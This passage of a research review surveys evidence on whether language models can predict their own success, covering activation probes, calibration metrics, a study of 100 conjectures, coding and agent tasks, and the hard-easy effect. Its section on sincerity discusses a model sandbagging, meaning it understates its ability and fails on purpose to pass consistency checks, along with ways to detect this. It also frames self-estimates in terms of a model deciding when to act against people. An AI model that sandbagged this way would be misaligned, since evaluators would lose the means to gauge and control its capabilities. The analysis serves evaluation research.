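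The researchers compared this method with asking the model for its confidence and with a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text. The comparison with the classifier tested whether the activations revealed anything beyond which questions look hard. The table gives each method's AUROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the activation and text methods only on trivia questions.

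| Questions | Activations | Stated confidence | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On factual questions, activations gave the best predictions for this model. For the other five models, the text method was slightly better on trivia but usually worse on new kinds of question. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", usually to questions at the low end of the scale. No method worked well on the maths word problems for any of the six models.

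One possible explanation is that the activation method had been trained only on trivia. In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers directly on maths and coding problems, and AUROC was above 0.7 in most settings. These classifiers read the activations before the model writes anything, even when reasoning is switched on, so they also avoid the problem of hidden reasoning.

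More reasoning made the predictions worse. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high increased its accuracy on maths from 87% to 92% but lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible classifier recovered most of the loss, so much of the information was still present but harder to extract. Success after long reasoning probably also depends on what the model works out while reasoning, which a measurement taken at the start can't fully capture.

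*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a method for estimating the probability that an agent's finished attempt succeeded. The method averages the activations from each of the agent's actions except the final submission. A classifier turns the average into a score, and a further step, fitted to past results, turns the score into a probability. Readings taken early in an attempt seem much less useful for telling whether it is going wrong. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, their activation classifiers had an average AUROC of about 0.51. This result doesn't count against using activations for estimates made before an attempt, because those are meant to show how hard the task is for the model.

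Activations are also harder to obtain, because outsiders can't read them in a closed model unless the developer helps. A simpler signal may do nearly as well. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict a related weakness, how sensitive a model's answers to physics questions were to shortcuts. An activation classifier had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.73 for a measure based on the model's uncertainty over its answers. With only 135 groups of questions, that difference could easily be chance. The paper recommends making this comparison before deciding that activations are worth the extra access.

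### Whether the reported estimate is sincere

A model might state one probability and act on another. Barkan and colleagues checked for this in an appendix to their contract experiment, in which each model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined the contract. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had made so far and looked for a probability threshold in each group that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, nearly all decisions fit such a threshold.

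The researchers then tested whether the thresholds made sense for an agent that wants more money. Suppose a model that has made no profit so far accepts a bet only when it puts its chance of success above 60%. At exactly 60% it should be indifferent, so a 60% chance of gaining a dollar must balance a 40% chance of losing one. This means losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much to the model as gaining one. The researchers repeated this calculation at each level of profit to work out how much each model valued different amounts of money. Every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent would. Every model was also averse to risk, so a declined bet can make a model look less confident than it is.

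This is good evidence that the stated numbers were connected to the decisions. However, each model gave its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it might have chosen the decision to fit the number it had just written.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence separately from their decisions to abstain. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and had each model rate its confidence in its answers. They later asked the same questions again and allowed the models to abstain. The earlier ratings helped to predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probability it gave its chosen answer.

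They also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They took the difference between its average activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on questions where that preference was weaker. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect, so something in the model that works like confidence was affecting its choices. The activations also held information about confidence that neither the stated ratings nor the answer probabilities fully captured, which means even a sincere report can be incomplete. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly found that the activations behind a stated rating contain more information than the answer probabilities do.

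These checks are much less reliable if a model has an incentive to seem weak. A model with an 80% chance of success could hide its ability by giving an estimate of 30% and declining the contract. Because its estimate and its choice agree, it would pass Barkan and colleagues' check as easily as an honest model whose chance really is 30%. A bet would reveal the deception only if the model's incentive to win outweighed its incentive to look weak, which is unlikely when the stakes are imaginary dollars. Running the task wouldn't help either if the model deliberately underperformed. The Delegate Game has the same weakness, because a model could also fail questions on purpose in the baseline test.

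A tester might be able to detect such a pretence from the model's activations, by training a classifier on harmless tasks, where the model has no reason to hold back, and then applying it to a dangerous one. If the classifier predicted success while the model's stated estimate was only 30%, that would be a warning sign. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' method did not transfer from trivia to school maths, and attacking a computer network or deceiving a reviewer is even less like trivia. Training the classifier on dangerous tasks would not solve the problem, because some of the failures it learned from might be deliberate.

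An easier check is to ask about the same task several times, sometimes saying that a high estimate will lead to tighter restrictions and sometimes that it will lead to looser ones. A sincere estimate should stay about the same, so a large shift would show that the model was adjusting its answer to the consequences. A stable estimate would be weaker evidence of sincerity, since a model that recognised the test could give the same false number every time.

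## Scoring the estimates against what happened

Every score for self-estimates is computed from the model's stated probability of success on each task and the outcome, recorded as 1 for success or 0 for failure. These are easy to collect, but developers seldom report the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration score in any of them.

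### A hundred conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They wanted conjectures that the model rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove in one or two focused sessions. The model then gave each one a probability of success between 50% and 99%. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model worked on all 100, searching the literature, running calculations and reviewing each other's arguments.

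An audit removed 13 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, including two that the model had solved while drawing up the list. The other five had faulty or unclear statements. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step. Some proofs assume certain geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't contain them yet.

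Let *pᵢ* be the forecast for problem *i*, *yᵢ* be 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not, and *N* be the number of problems, here 87.

- *Overconfidence* is (Σ*pᵢ* − Σ*yᵢ*)/*N*. The forecasts add up to 53.67 expected successes, so it is (53.67 − 9)/87 = 0.513. In other words, the average forecast was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103.
- The *Brier score* is Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²/*N*. A solved problem with a forecast of 85% adds 0.0225 to the sum, and an unsolved one with a forecast of 90% adds 0.81. The average over all 87 is 0.351.
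- *ECE* sorts the forecasts into bands. For each band it takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate, ignoring the sign, and multiplies it by the band's share of the problems. The sum over the bands is 0.513.
- *AUROC* pairs every solved problem with every unsolved one. A pair counts 1 if the solved problem had the higher forecast, ½ if the forecasts were equal and 0 otherwise. There are 9 × 78 = 702 pairs, and they add up to 501.5, so the average is 0.714.

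The table shows the five bands, with the number of successes the model's forecasts implied and the number it achieved.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Success rate | Expected successes | Actual successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 22.07 | 2 | 20.07 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 11.80 | 1 | 10.80 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 12.30 | 3 | 9.30 |
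| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 6.60 | 3 | 3.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The differences add up to 44.67, and dividing by 87 gives the ECE of 0.513. The ECE equals the overconfidence here because the model was too optimistic in every band. The two scores differ when a model is too optimistic in some bands and too pessimistic in others. For example, if a model estimates a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and solves 70% of them, and estimates 10% on the other half and solves 30%, its overconfidence is zero but its ECE is 0.2.

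The model's Brier score was worse than it would have been with either of two constant forecasts. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened. Forecasting the true success rate of 10.3% every time would score 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093, although nobody could have known that rate in advance.

If the true chance of success is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. With the study's averages, the first term is 0.264 and the second is 0.093. Their sum, 0.356, is close to the actual score of 0.351, so most of the model's bad score came from forecasts that were too high overall.

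ECE doesn't reward honest estimates in the same way, because a forecaster can bring it close to zero by always stating the overall success rate, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. On these 87 problems, a constant estimate of 10.3% would have had a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### Fixing the level and fixing the ranking

The forecasts were much too high but still somewhat useful for choosing problems. Four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more were successes (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). Someone with time to try only 17 problems could expect 1.8 successes by picking at random, but would have had four by picking the problems with the highest forecasts.

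That comparison is reliable only if the model put equal effort into every problem, but Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much it put into each one. If the model spent longer on problems where it had rated its chances highly, its forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

Anyone with a record of past results can correct the level. The *odds* of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 75% chance has odds of 3. Suppose a mathematician divides the odds behind each of the model's forecasts by 16. A forecast of 50% becomes 6%, 75% becomes 16% and 90% becomes 36%. The 87 corrected forecasts now add up to about nine expected successes, and the Brier score falls from 0.351 to about 0.087. The AUROC is still 0.714, because every problem keeps its place in the order. (The figure of 16 was chosen to fit these same results, so the correction would probably do less well on new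 problems.)

This is a simple case of *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to known results. It can work with fairly little data. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a tool for estimating how uncertain other models are, fitting it to about 100 examples with known answers cut ECE from 0.271 to 0.050.

A correction formula cannot fix poor ranking, because it gives problems with the same estimate the same corrected estimate. The ten tasks that all had a 30% forecast, for example, would still share one forecast after correction. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that a correction leaves AUROC unchanged if it always turns a higher forecast into a higher corrected forecast. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes the extreme case,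 a set of biomedical questions so hard that the confidence scores had an AUROC of about 0.5. That is no better than chance, so the scores held almost no information for a correction to use.

Corrections also depend on the new tasks resembling the old ones. Afrin and Shihab had 13 language models judge whether answers in eight subjects were correct. When they fitted a correction called Platt scaling on one subject and applied it to another, it made the estimates worse in 34% of cases. A simpler correction, fitted to only 16 results from the new subject, made them worse in 9%.

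Even the direction of the error can change. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 for the probability that various biological hypotheses were true. The models ranked the hypotheses about as well as ChatGPT ranked the conjectures, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their probabilities were too low, so dividing the odds by 16 would have made them much worse. A correction learned on one kind of question may therefore not suit another, though these forecasts were about biology rather than the models' own success. An opponent who changes tactics could similarly make a correction inaccurate.

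A low ECE after correction can also be misleading. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports corrections that often cut calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03. But most of the methods tended to compress the forecasts into a narrow range near the overall success rate, so the forecasts no longer distinguished between items very well.

### When the model picks the problems

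Khaitan and colleagues tested only problems that the model had picked as promising, which can produce overconfidence on those problems even if the model's estimates are right on average. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. It estimates 60% for 100 of them and about 4% for the rest, so its average estimate is correct at 10%. But if it picks only the problems it rates above 50%, it will be overconfident by 50 percentage points on those, because it has picked only problems it overestimated.

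The 51-point gap is therefore a better guide to what happens when a model chooses what to attempt, which is the relevant case for a model deciding when to act against people. It is a poor measure of how overconfident the model is about mathematics in general.

The request may also have pushed the estimates up, because the model had to find 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success, whether or not it knew of that many. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts were between 50% and 59%. We would expect this if the model inflated some estimates to reach 100 problems, but sincere estimates could also cluster there.

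The study's data include no forecasts below 50%. If the model can recognise hopeless problems, its AUROC over the full range of forecasts could be well above 0.714. The model might also have solved some problems that it would have rated at 20%, but the study could not test this.

There is almost no evidence at the top of the range either. Only one of the 87 forecasts reached 90%, the decision threshold in the earlier examples, and the model failed to solve that problem. It had reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Khaitan and colleagues repeatedly saw the model make this mistake, treating a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a full proof.

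### How much nine successes can show

With so few successes, chance could have changed the success rate a lot. The researchers give a 95% range of 5.5% to 18.5%, using the *Wilson interval* formula. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the average forecast, so bad luck can't explain the overconfidence.

The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would have given 3.9% to 16.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such ranges are usually too narrow for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the range then has no width. For the single failure at 90%, it would put the true success rate at exactly zero. The Wilson interval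 runs from 0% to 79%, which better reflects the uncertainty left by one failure. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

The evidence that the estimates rank problems correctly is weaker than the evidence that they are overconfident. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 10% to 47% on the 17 highest-rated problems and 3% to 16% on the rest, so the intervals overlap. If the nine successes had been scattered at random, at least four would have landed among the top 17 about 7% of the time.

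Even that calculation assumes the problems were independent, and they weren't. One argument solved two linked problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces, and another solved three linked problems about the geometry of surfaces, so the nine successes came from about six separate ideas. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as only one observation. The paper recommends a standard error that allows for such groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it is also unreliable on small tests.

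Khaitan and colleagues accounted for links between problems by resampling whole groups of related problems instead of single ones. Across all 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, including the five with faulty statements, this gave a 95% range for AUROC of 0.407 to 0.906. The range includes 0.5, the score expected from random ranking, so the model's apparent skill at ranking could be luck. Nearly all of the evidence for that skill comes from the lesser-known conjectures. The model solved only one of the better-known ones, and had given it a 50% chance, the lowest forecast allowed.

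Small samples also inflate the ECE of well-calibrated models. Suppose a model correctly gives itself a 50% chance on each of ten tasks. It will solve exactly five only about a quarter of the time, and the average gap between its forecast and its success rate will be 12 percentage points. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps due to chance don't cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 examples in 15 bands, and the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was smaller when every band held the same number of examples. The choice of bands made little difference in the conjecture study, because the model was overconfident in every band, so merging them would leave the ECE at 0.513.

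A high AUROC can also reflect how long an attempt has run rather than self-knowledge. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, where agents gave a forecast at every step, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three test environments. It matched or beat the trained agent's stated confidence in two of them, probably because failing attempts tend to run longer, so a late step itself suggests failure. Comparing forecasts made at the same step removes this advantage.

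### What counts as solving a problem

Extra attempts raise the success rate in research mathematics too, as they did on the command-line tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other models solved none. Over repeated attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five (7%). A predicted success rate of 7% would have been accurate for repeated attempts but more than twice the actual rate for a single attempt.

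Astra solved two of the five conjectures on every attempt, six out of six for one and four out of four for the other. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and each of the last two in one of three. If attempts are independent, a problem with a one-in-three chance of being solved on each attempt has about a 70% chance of being solved at least once in three. A 70% forecast that assumed three attempts would look overconfident if only one were made, because a single attempt at such a problem will usually fail.

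The study of 100 conjectures had a similar mismatch. The model forecast its chances for one or two sessions, but the work went on for three weeks with several copies running in parallel. If that was more effort than the forecasts covered, the model was even more overconfident than the scores indicate.

Faulty wording in a problem can produce false successes. One conjecture allowed a number *a* to be zero, in which case its main equation held automatically. Another left out a technical condition. The model found correct answers to both as written, without solving the problems the mathematicians had meant to pose. Counting those two answers would have raised the successes from 9 to 11 of the 92 problems still open at the time of the forecasts and lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660.

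Checking the proofs by computer doesn't catch this, because a program like Lean confirms only that a proof fits the statement it was given, and that statement may be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of more than 7,500 mathematical statements written for Lean, reports fixes to 291 that did not match the intended problem. Its maintainers regularly run automatic provers on the collection, and inspecting the results mainly turns up faulty statements. A badly stated problem is often much easier than the real one, so the harder the real problems are, the larger the share of apparent successes that will be false.

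Forecasts can be hard to score when the problem is vaguely worded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system solved one version of such a problem before people on a mathematics forum had agreed on what Erdős meant. After they agreed, a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and the extended version solved the intended problem. Someone scoring a forecast after the first proof could reasonably have marked it right or wrong.

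Strict marking can produce false failures too. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs written in Lean, so a model that finds a correct argument but can't translate it into Lean gets no credit. If a tester asked a model whether it could solve a problem but counted only a Lean proof as success, the model would look more overconfident than it was.

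## How well models predict success on hard tasks

Language models usually overestimate their chances on hard tasks when no opponent is involved. Their estimates often distinguish the tasks they will solve from the ones they won't, but not reliably. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether these estimates are most accurate before, during or after a task.

### Short coding tasks

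In their first and simplest experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench test set before it wrote any code. Each model then attempted all the tasks in separate runs. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

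As mentioned earlier, every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5.

To see whether stronger models did better, the researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four standard tests of coding and academic knowledge. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every increase in average score, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. But the Claude models were partly catching up to the others, since most had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

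No people attempted the same tasks, so we don't know whether programmers would have predicted their own results better than the models did. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures where models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better.

### Estimates during a long repair

On a longer task, a model can revise its estimate as it learns more. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software bugs to fix from the SWE-bench Verified collection. After each command, they asked the model to estimate its chance of success, and they asked once more after it had reviewed its submitted answer.

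Most models did not get better at estimating their chances of success as they worked on the repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest of the ten models at the repairs.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the work and then fell below its starting value. At first, their confidence climbed faster on repairs that eventually succeeded than on those that failed, but it kept climbing on the failures and the difference shrank. Early estimates were therefore more useful for spotting failures than estimates near the end. Several Sonnet models again became much better at telling successes from failures when they reviewed their submitted answers.

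By contrast, most of OpenAI's models got better at separating successes from failures as they worked. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC at the final review than after their first command.

The researchers had also expected reasoning models to do better, because their training might teach them to notice mistakes and change course. The four they tested were no better than the other models, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and AUROC.

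### Judging a finished repair

Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before and after the work on a harder collection, SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 100 lines of code across four files. For each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, one copy of a model wrote the fix and three other copies of the same model estimated its chance of success. The first read the existing code and gave its estimate before the work began. The second reviewed the finished fix. The third also reviewed the finished fix, but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. None of the three could run the code.

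The table shows each model's success rate, its average estimate from each method, and the AUROC of those estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate from a review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate from a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
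| AUROC from a review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC from a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models mostly erred by overestimating their chances of success. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%. With every method, every model would have had a better Brier score if it had answered 50% each time.

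For all three models, the estimate made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than the review, even though the reviewing copy had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard, as in the dark-mode example described earlier. But the differences are only 0.02 to 0.09, and none is statistically significant. If timing made no difference, the earlier estimate would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight.

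Asking models to look for bugs gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every model. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of success because it followed the pattern of the surrounding code. The copy looking for bugs gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

When most repairs fail, though, anything that lowers the estimates improves calibration, whether or not the model has found a real problem. The researchers therefore checked whether the bug search lowered estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes, so the search made them lower overall but barely helped separate failures from successes. A correction formula fitted to past results improved calibration much more, with an ECE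 of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These two models may have been finding real faults, but with so few successful repairs, the differences could be chance.

Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure (with 50% as the dividing line) on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A second opinion from another company's model would therefore not have helped much. In the earlier example of many systems deciding separately whether to act, shared errors like these would make the decisions less independent than one might expect from the number of systems.

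Kaddour and colleagues also had copies of each model read the record of the work when it was a quarter, half and three-quarters done. Confidence fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate. But it fell more on repairs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so a supervisor who stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

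Barkan and colleagues found the opposite in the Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer whose instructions included looking for signs of confusion, which unfinished work is likely to contain.

### When later estimates are better

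In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer advantage for late estimates. They gave five openly available models questions that require a lot of searching or expert knowledge, and let them make up to 80 web searches and page visits. The models stated their confidence with every action. The average AUROC of these estimates was about 0.60 halfway through the work, still below 0.70 when 90% of it was done, and 0.85 at the final step.

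The researchers think this happens because the models keep changing direction. In one question, the model had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, and then for both together. Its confidence gradually fell from 70% to 55%. Then it found the Wikipedia page on Francis Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85% and later 95%. The early estimates were based on searches it soon gave up, so they had little to do with whether it would find the answer.

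In the question set this one came from, 87% of runs included at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 up to the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

Late confidence was still far too high. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, against a success rate of 31%.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, controlled a simulated body in a house. The 100 tasks ranged from simple gestures to chores such as mopping up a stain and then sitting down. Before starting, each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that its list would turn out exactly right. Afterwards, it listed the requirements it thought it had met and again gave a probability.

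The second list was more accurate and its probabilities were better calibrated for all eight models, but its AUROC was higher for only five. GPT-6.1 Terra's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.86, while GPT-6 Luna's fell from 0.87 to 0.81. A model can therefore judge more of its results correctly after the task even though its probabilities are a worse guide to which of those judgments are wrong.

The models tended to overestimate what they had achieved, even when they could see the results. One reason was that they often missed setbacks caused by the simulator, which sometimes interfered, for example by making the body drop what it was holding or by turning the lights back on. In one case, a model's bread was lying on the floor in front of it, but the model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread.

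This interference resembles an opponent's resistance more closely than any other evidence from tasks without an opponent. But it followed fixed rules, happened at most three times per task and always left the task possible, whereas a person trying to stop the model could choose the most damaging moment and adapt to what the model did next. A model that overlooks accidental setbacks might well overlook deliberate ones too, but the experiment did not test that.

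### Why the studies disagree about timing

The disagreement may come partly from how much a model can check at the end of a task. A model that has found Francis Bartels can compare him with every clue in the question, and a model in the simulated house can look at the room. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reviewers could only read the code, and the fix then had to pass tests they had not seen.

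The kind of task could also matter. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with three models on command-line tasks, where each command can change files and later steps have to build on earlier ones. The models changed direction less often, and their confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78. But their final estimates were still the best, at 0.79 to 0.87. So the use of coding tasks can't by itself explain why early estimates did as well as late ones in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The difference between the studies is more likely due to the models on the command-line tasks being able to run their programs and see what happened, although neither study tested this separately.

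The two studies also took their early estimates at different stages. Kaddour and colleagues took their first estimate after the model had explored the code it would have to change. Li and colleagues took their early estimates when models had made only a few searches and might have been looking in the wrong place. Li and colleagues' estimates may be mostly about the model's current idea, while Kaddour and colleagues' estimate is about the difficulty of the whole task.

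Differences between models also matter. Barkan and colleagues used the same repairs and questions throughout their experiment, yet most OpenAI models improved with time, while the Sonnet models improved at first and then got worse. The studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because the differences Kaddour and colleagues found were so small.

Which estimate is most useful depends on the consequences of failure. If a model can try again freely, an accurate estimate at the end of an attempt is valuable. Li and colleagues found that restarting a search when final confidence was below 90% produced more correct answers than pausing midway to rethink, for a similar number of steps. But if a failed attempt would alert someone, as in the cyberattack example, an estimate at the end comes too late. The model then needs one before the attempt or early in it, and on long tasks these early estimates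 have mostly been weak.

### The effect of difficulty

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models gave their confidence along with their answers rather than beforehand. Across all the questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

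Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a test, *LifeEval*, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is told a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and guesses how old they will be when they die. It also states the probability that its guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The real probability comes from official life tables.

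When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their real probability of success was under 10%. When it only had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the real probability was 92%. The real probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, while confidence rose by only 46.

A model whose confidence changes too little with difficulty will overestimate its chances on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. Suppose its estimate is always 40 percentage points plus half its true chance of success. On tasks it solves 10% of the time, it estimates a 45% chance, which is far too high. The same formula gives a correct estimate of 80% on tasks it solves 80% of the time, and an estimate of 88%, which is too low, on tasks it solves 96% of the time.

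In LifeEval, overconfidence grew by an average of about 7 points in the ordinary chat models for every 10 points of added difficulty, but by less than 2 in the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted its confidence as the tasks got harder.

The LifeEval result is much better for reasoning than what Barkan and colleagues found on software repairs. This may be because a model can use reasoning to work out the spread of human lifespans, but has no similar way to work out whether its code will pass unseen tests. LifeEval also measures how well a model judges uncertainty in the world, which is not quite the same as judging its own skill.

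Estimates that models make before attempting practical tasks may respond better to difficulty. Suvarna and colleagues tested three models on two sets of command-line tasks, one considerably harder than the other. The models were far too confident on both sets, but their estimates fell nearly as much as their success rates on the harder one, so overconfidence grew by only two or three points.

### Whether more capable models judge themselves better

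The hard-easy effect makes it difficult to judge how well models predict success on hard tasks, because a task that is hard for a weak model may be easy for a strong one. If both models give the same estimate, the strong one will appear to predict its own success better only because it succeeds more often.

Something similar may have happened in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which mainly studies whether agents can judge and control how long they work. In early experiments, the researchers also asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch, using only its documentation and a working copy whose source code was hidden, and then to score their finished work from 0 to 100. They compared each score with the percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passed.

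Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61%. Both overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their self-scores were only weakly related to how well they had done on a particular program. The researchers then tested two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82% and consistently overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 passed 97% and usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

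The quality of the work changed more between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 than the self-scores did. Opus 4.8's average self-score must have been about 85, and Opus 5's typical self-score was in the mid-80s or a little lower. Opus 5's real scores averaged 97%, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. When it did badly, it could be as wrong as the others. On one especially large program, the source code of the PHP language, both newer models realised that they had done poorly but still gave themselves about 70. Their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

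The comparison between the older and newer pairs has other weaknesses. The older models gave their score at the end of the job, while the newer ones answered a separate question afterwards. Neither prompt defined the score as the share of tests passed, so a model might have been rating the overall quality of its work instead.

Suvarna and colleagues' results show the same problem more clearly, because all three models answered the same question before starting. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and Tmax-9B is a version of it with extra training on command-line work. GLM-5.2 is much larger. In the table, each model's average estimate is its success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

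| Task set | Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |
| Easier | Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| Easier | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| Harder | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 points | 63% |
| Harder | Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 points | 56% |
| Harder | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 points | 77% |

On the easier set, the extra training cut overconfidence by 16 points, about 13 from solving more tasks and only 3 from lower estimates. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident model even though it gave the highest estimates. Its estimates are more trustworthy on tasks like these, but it might be as overconfident as Qwen3.5-9B on tasks hard enough to reduce its success rate to 42%.

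The conjecture study described earlier fits this pattern. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra is far more capable than any of these models, but on open mathematical problems it picked itself, it predicted a 62% success rate and solved 10%.

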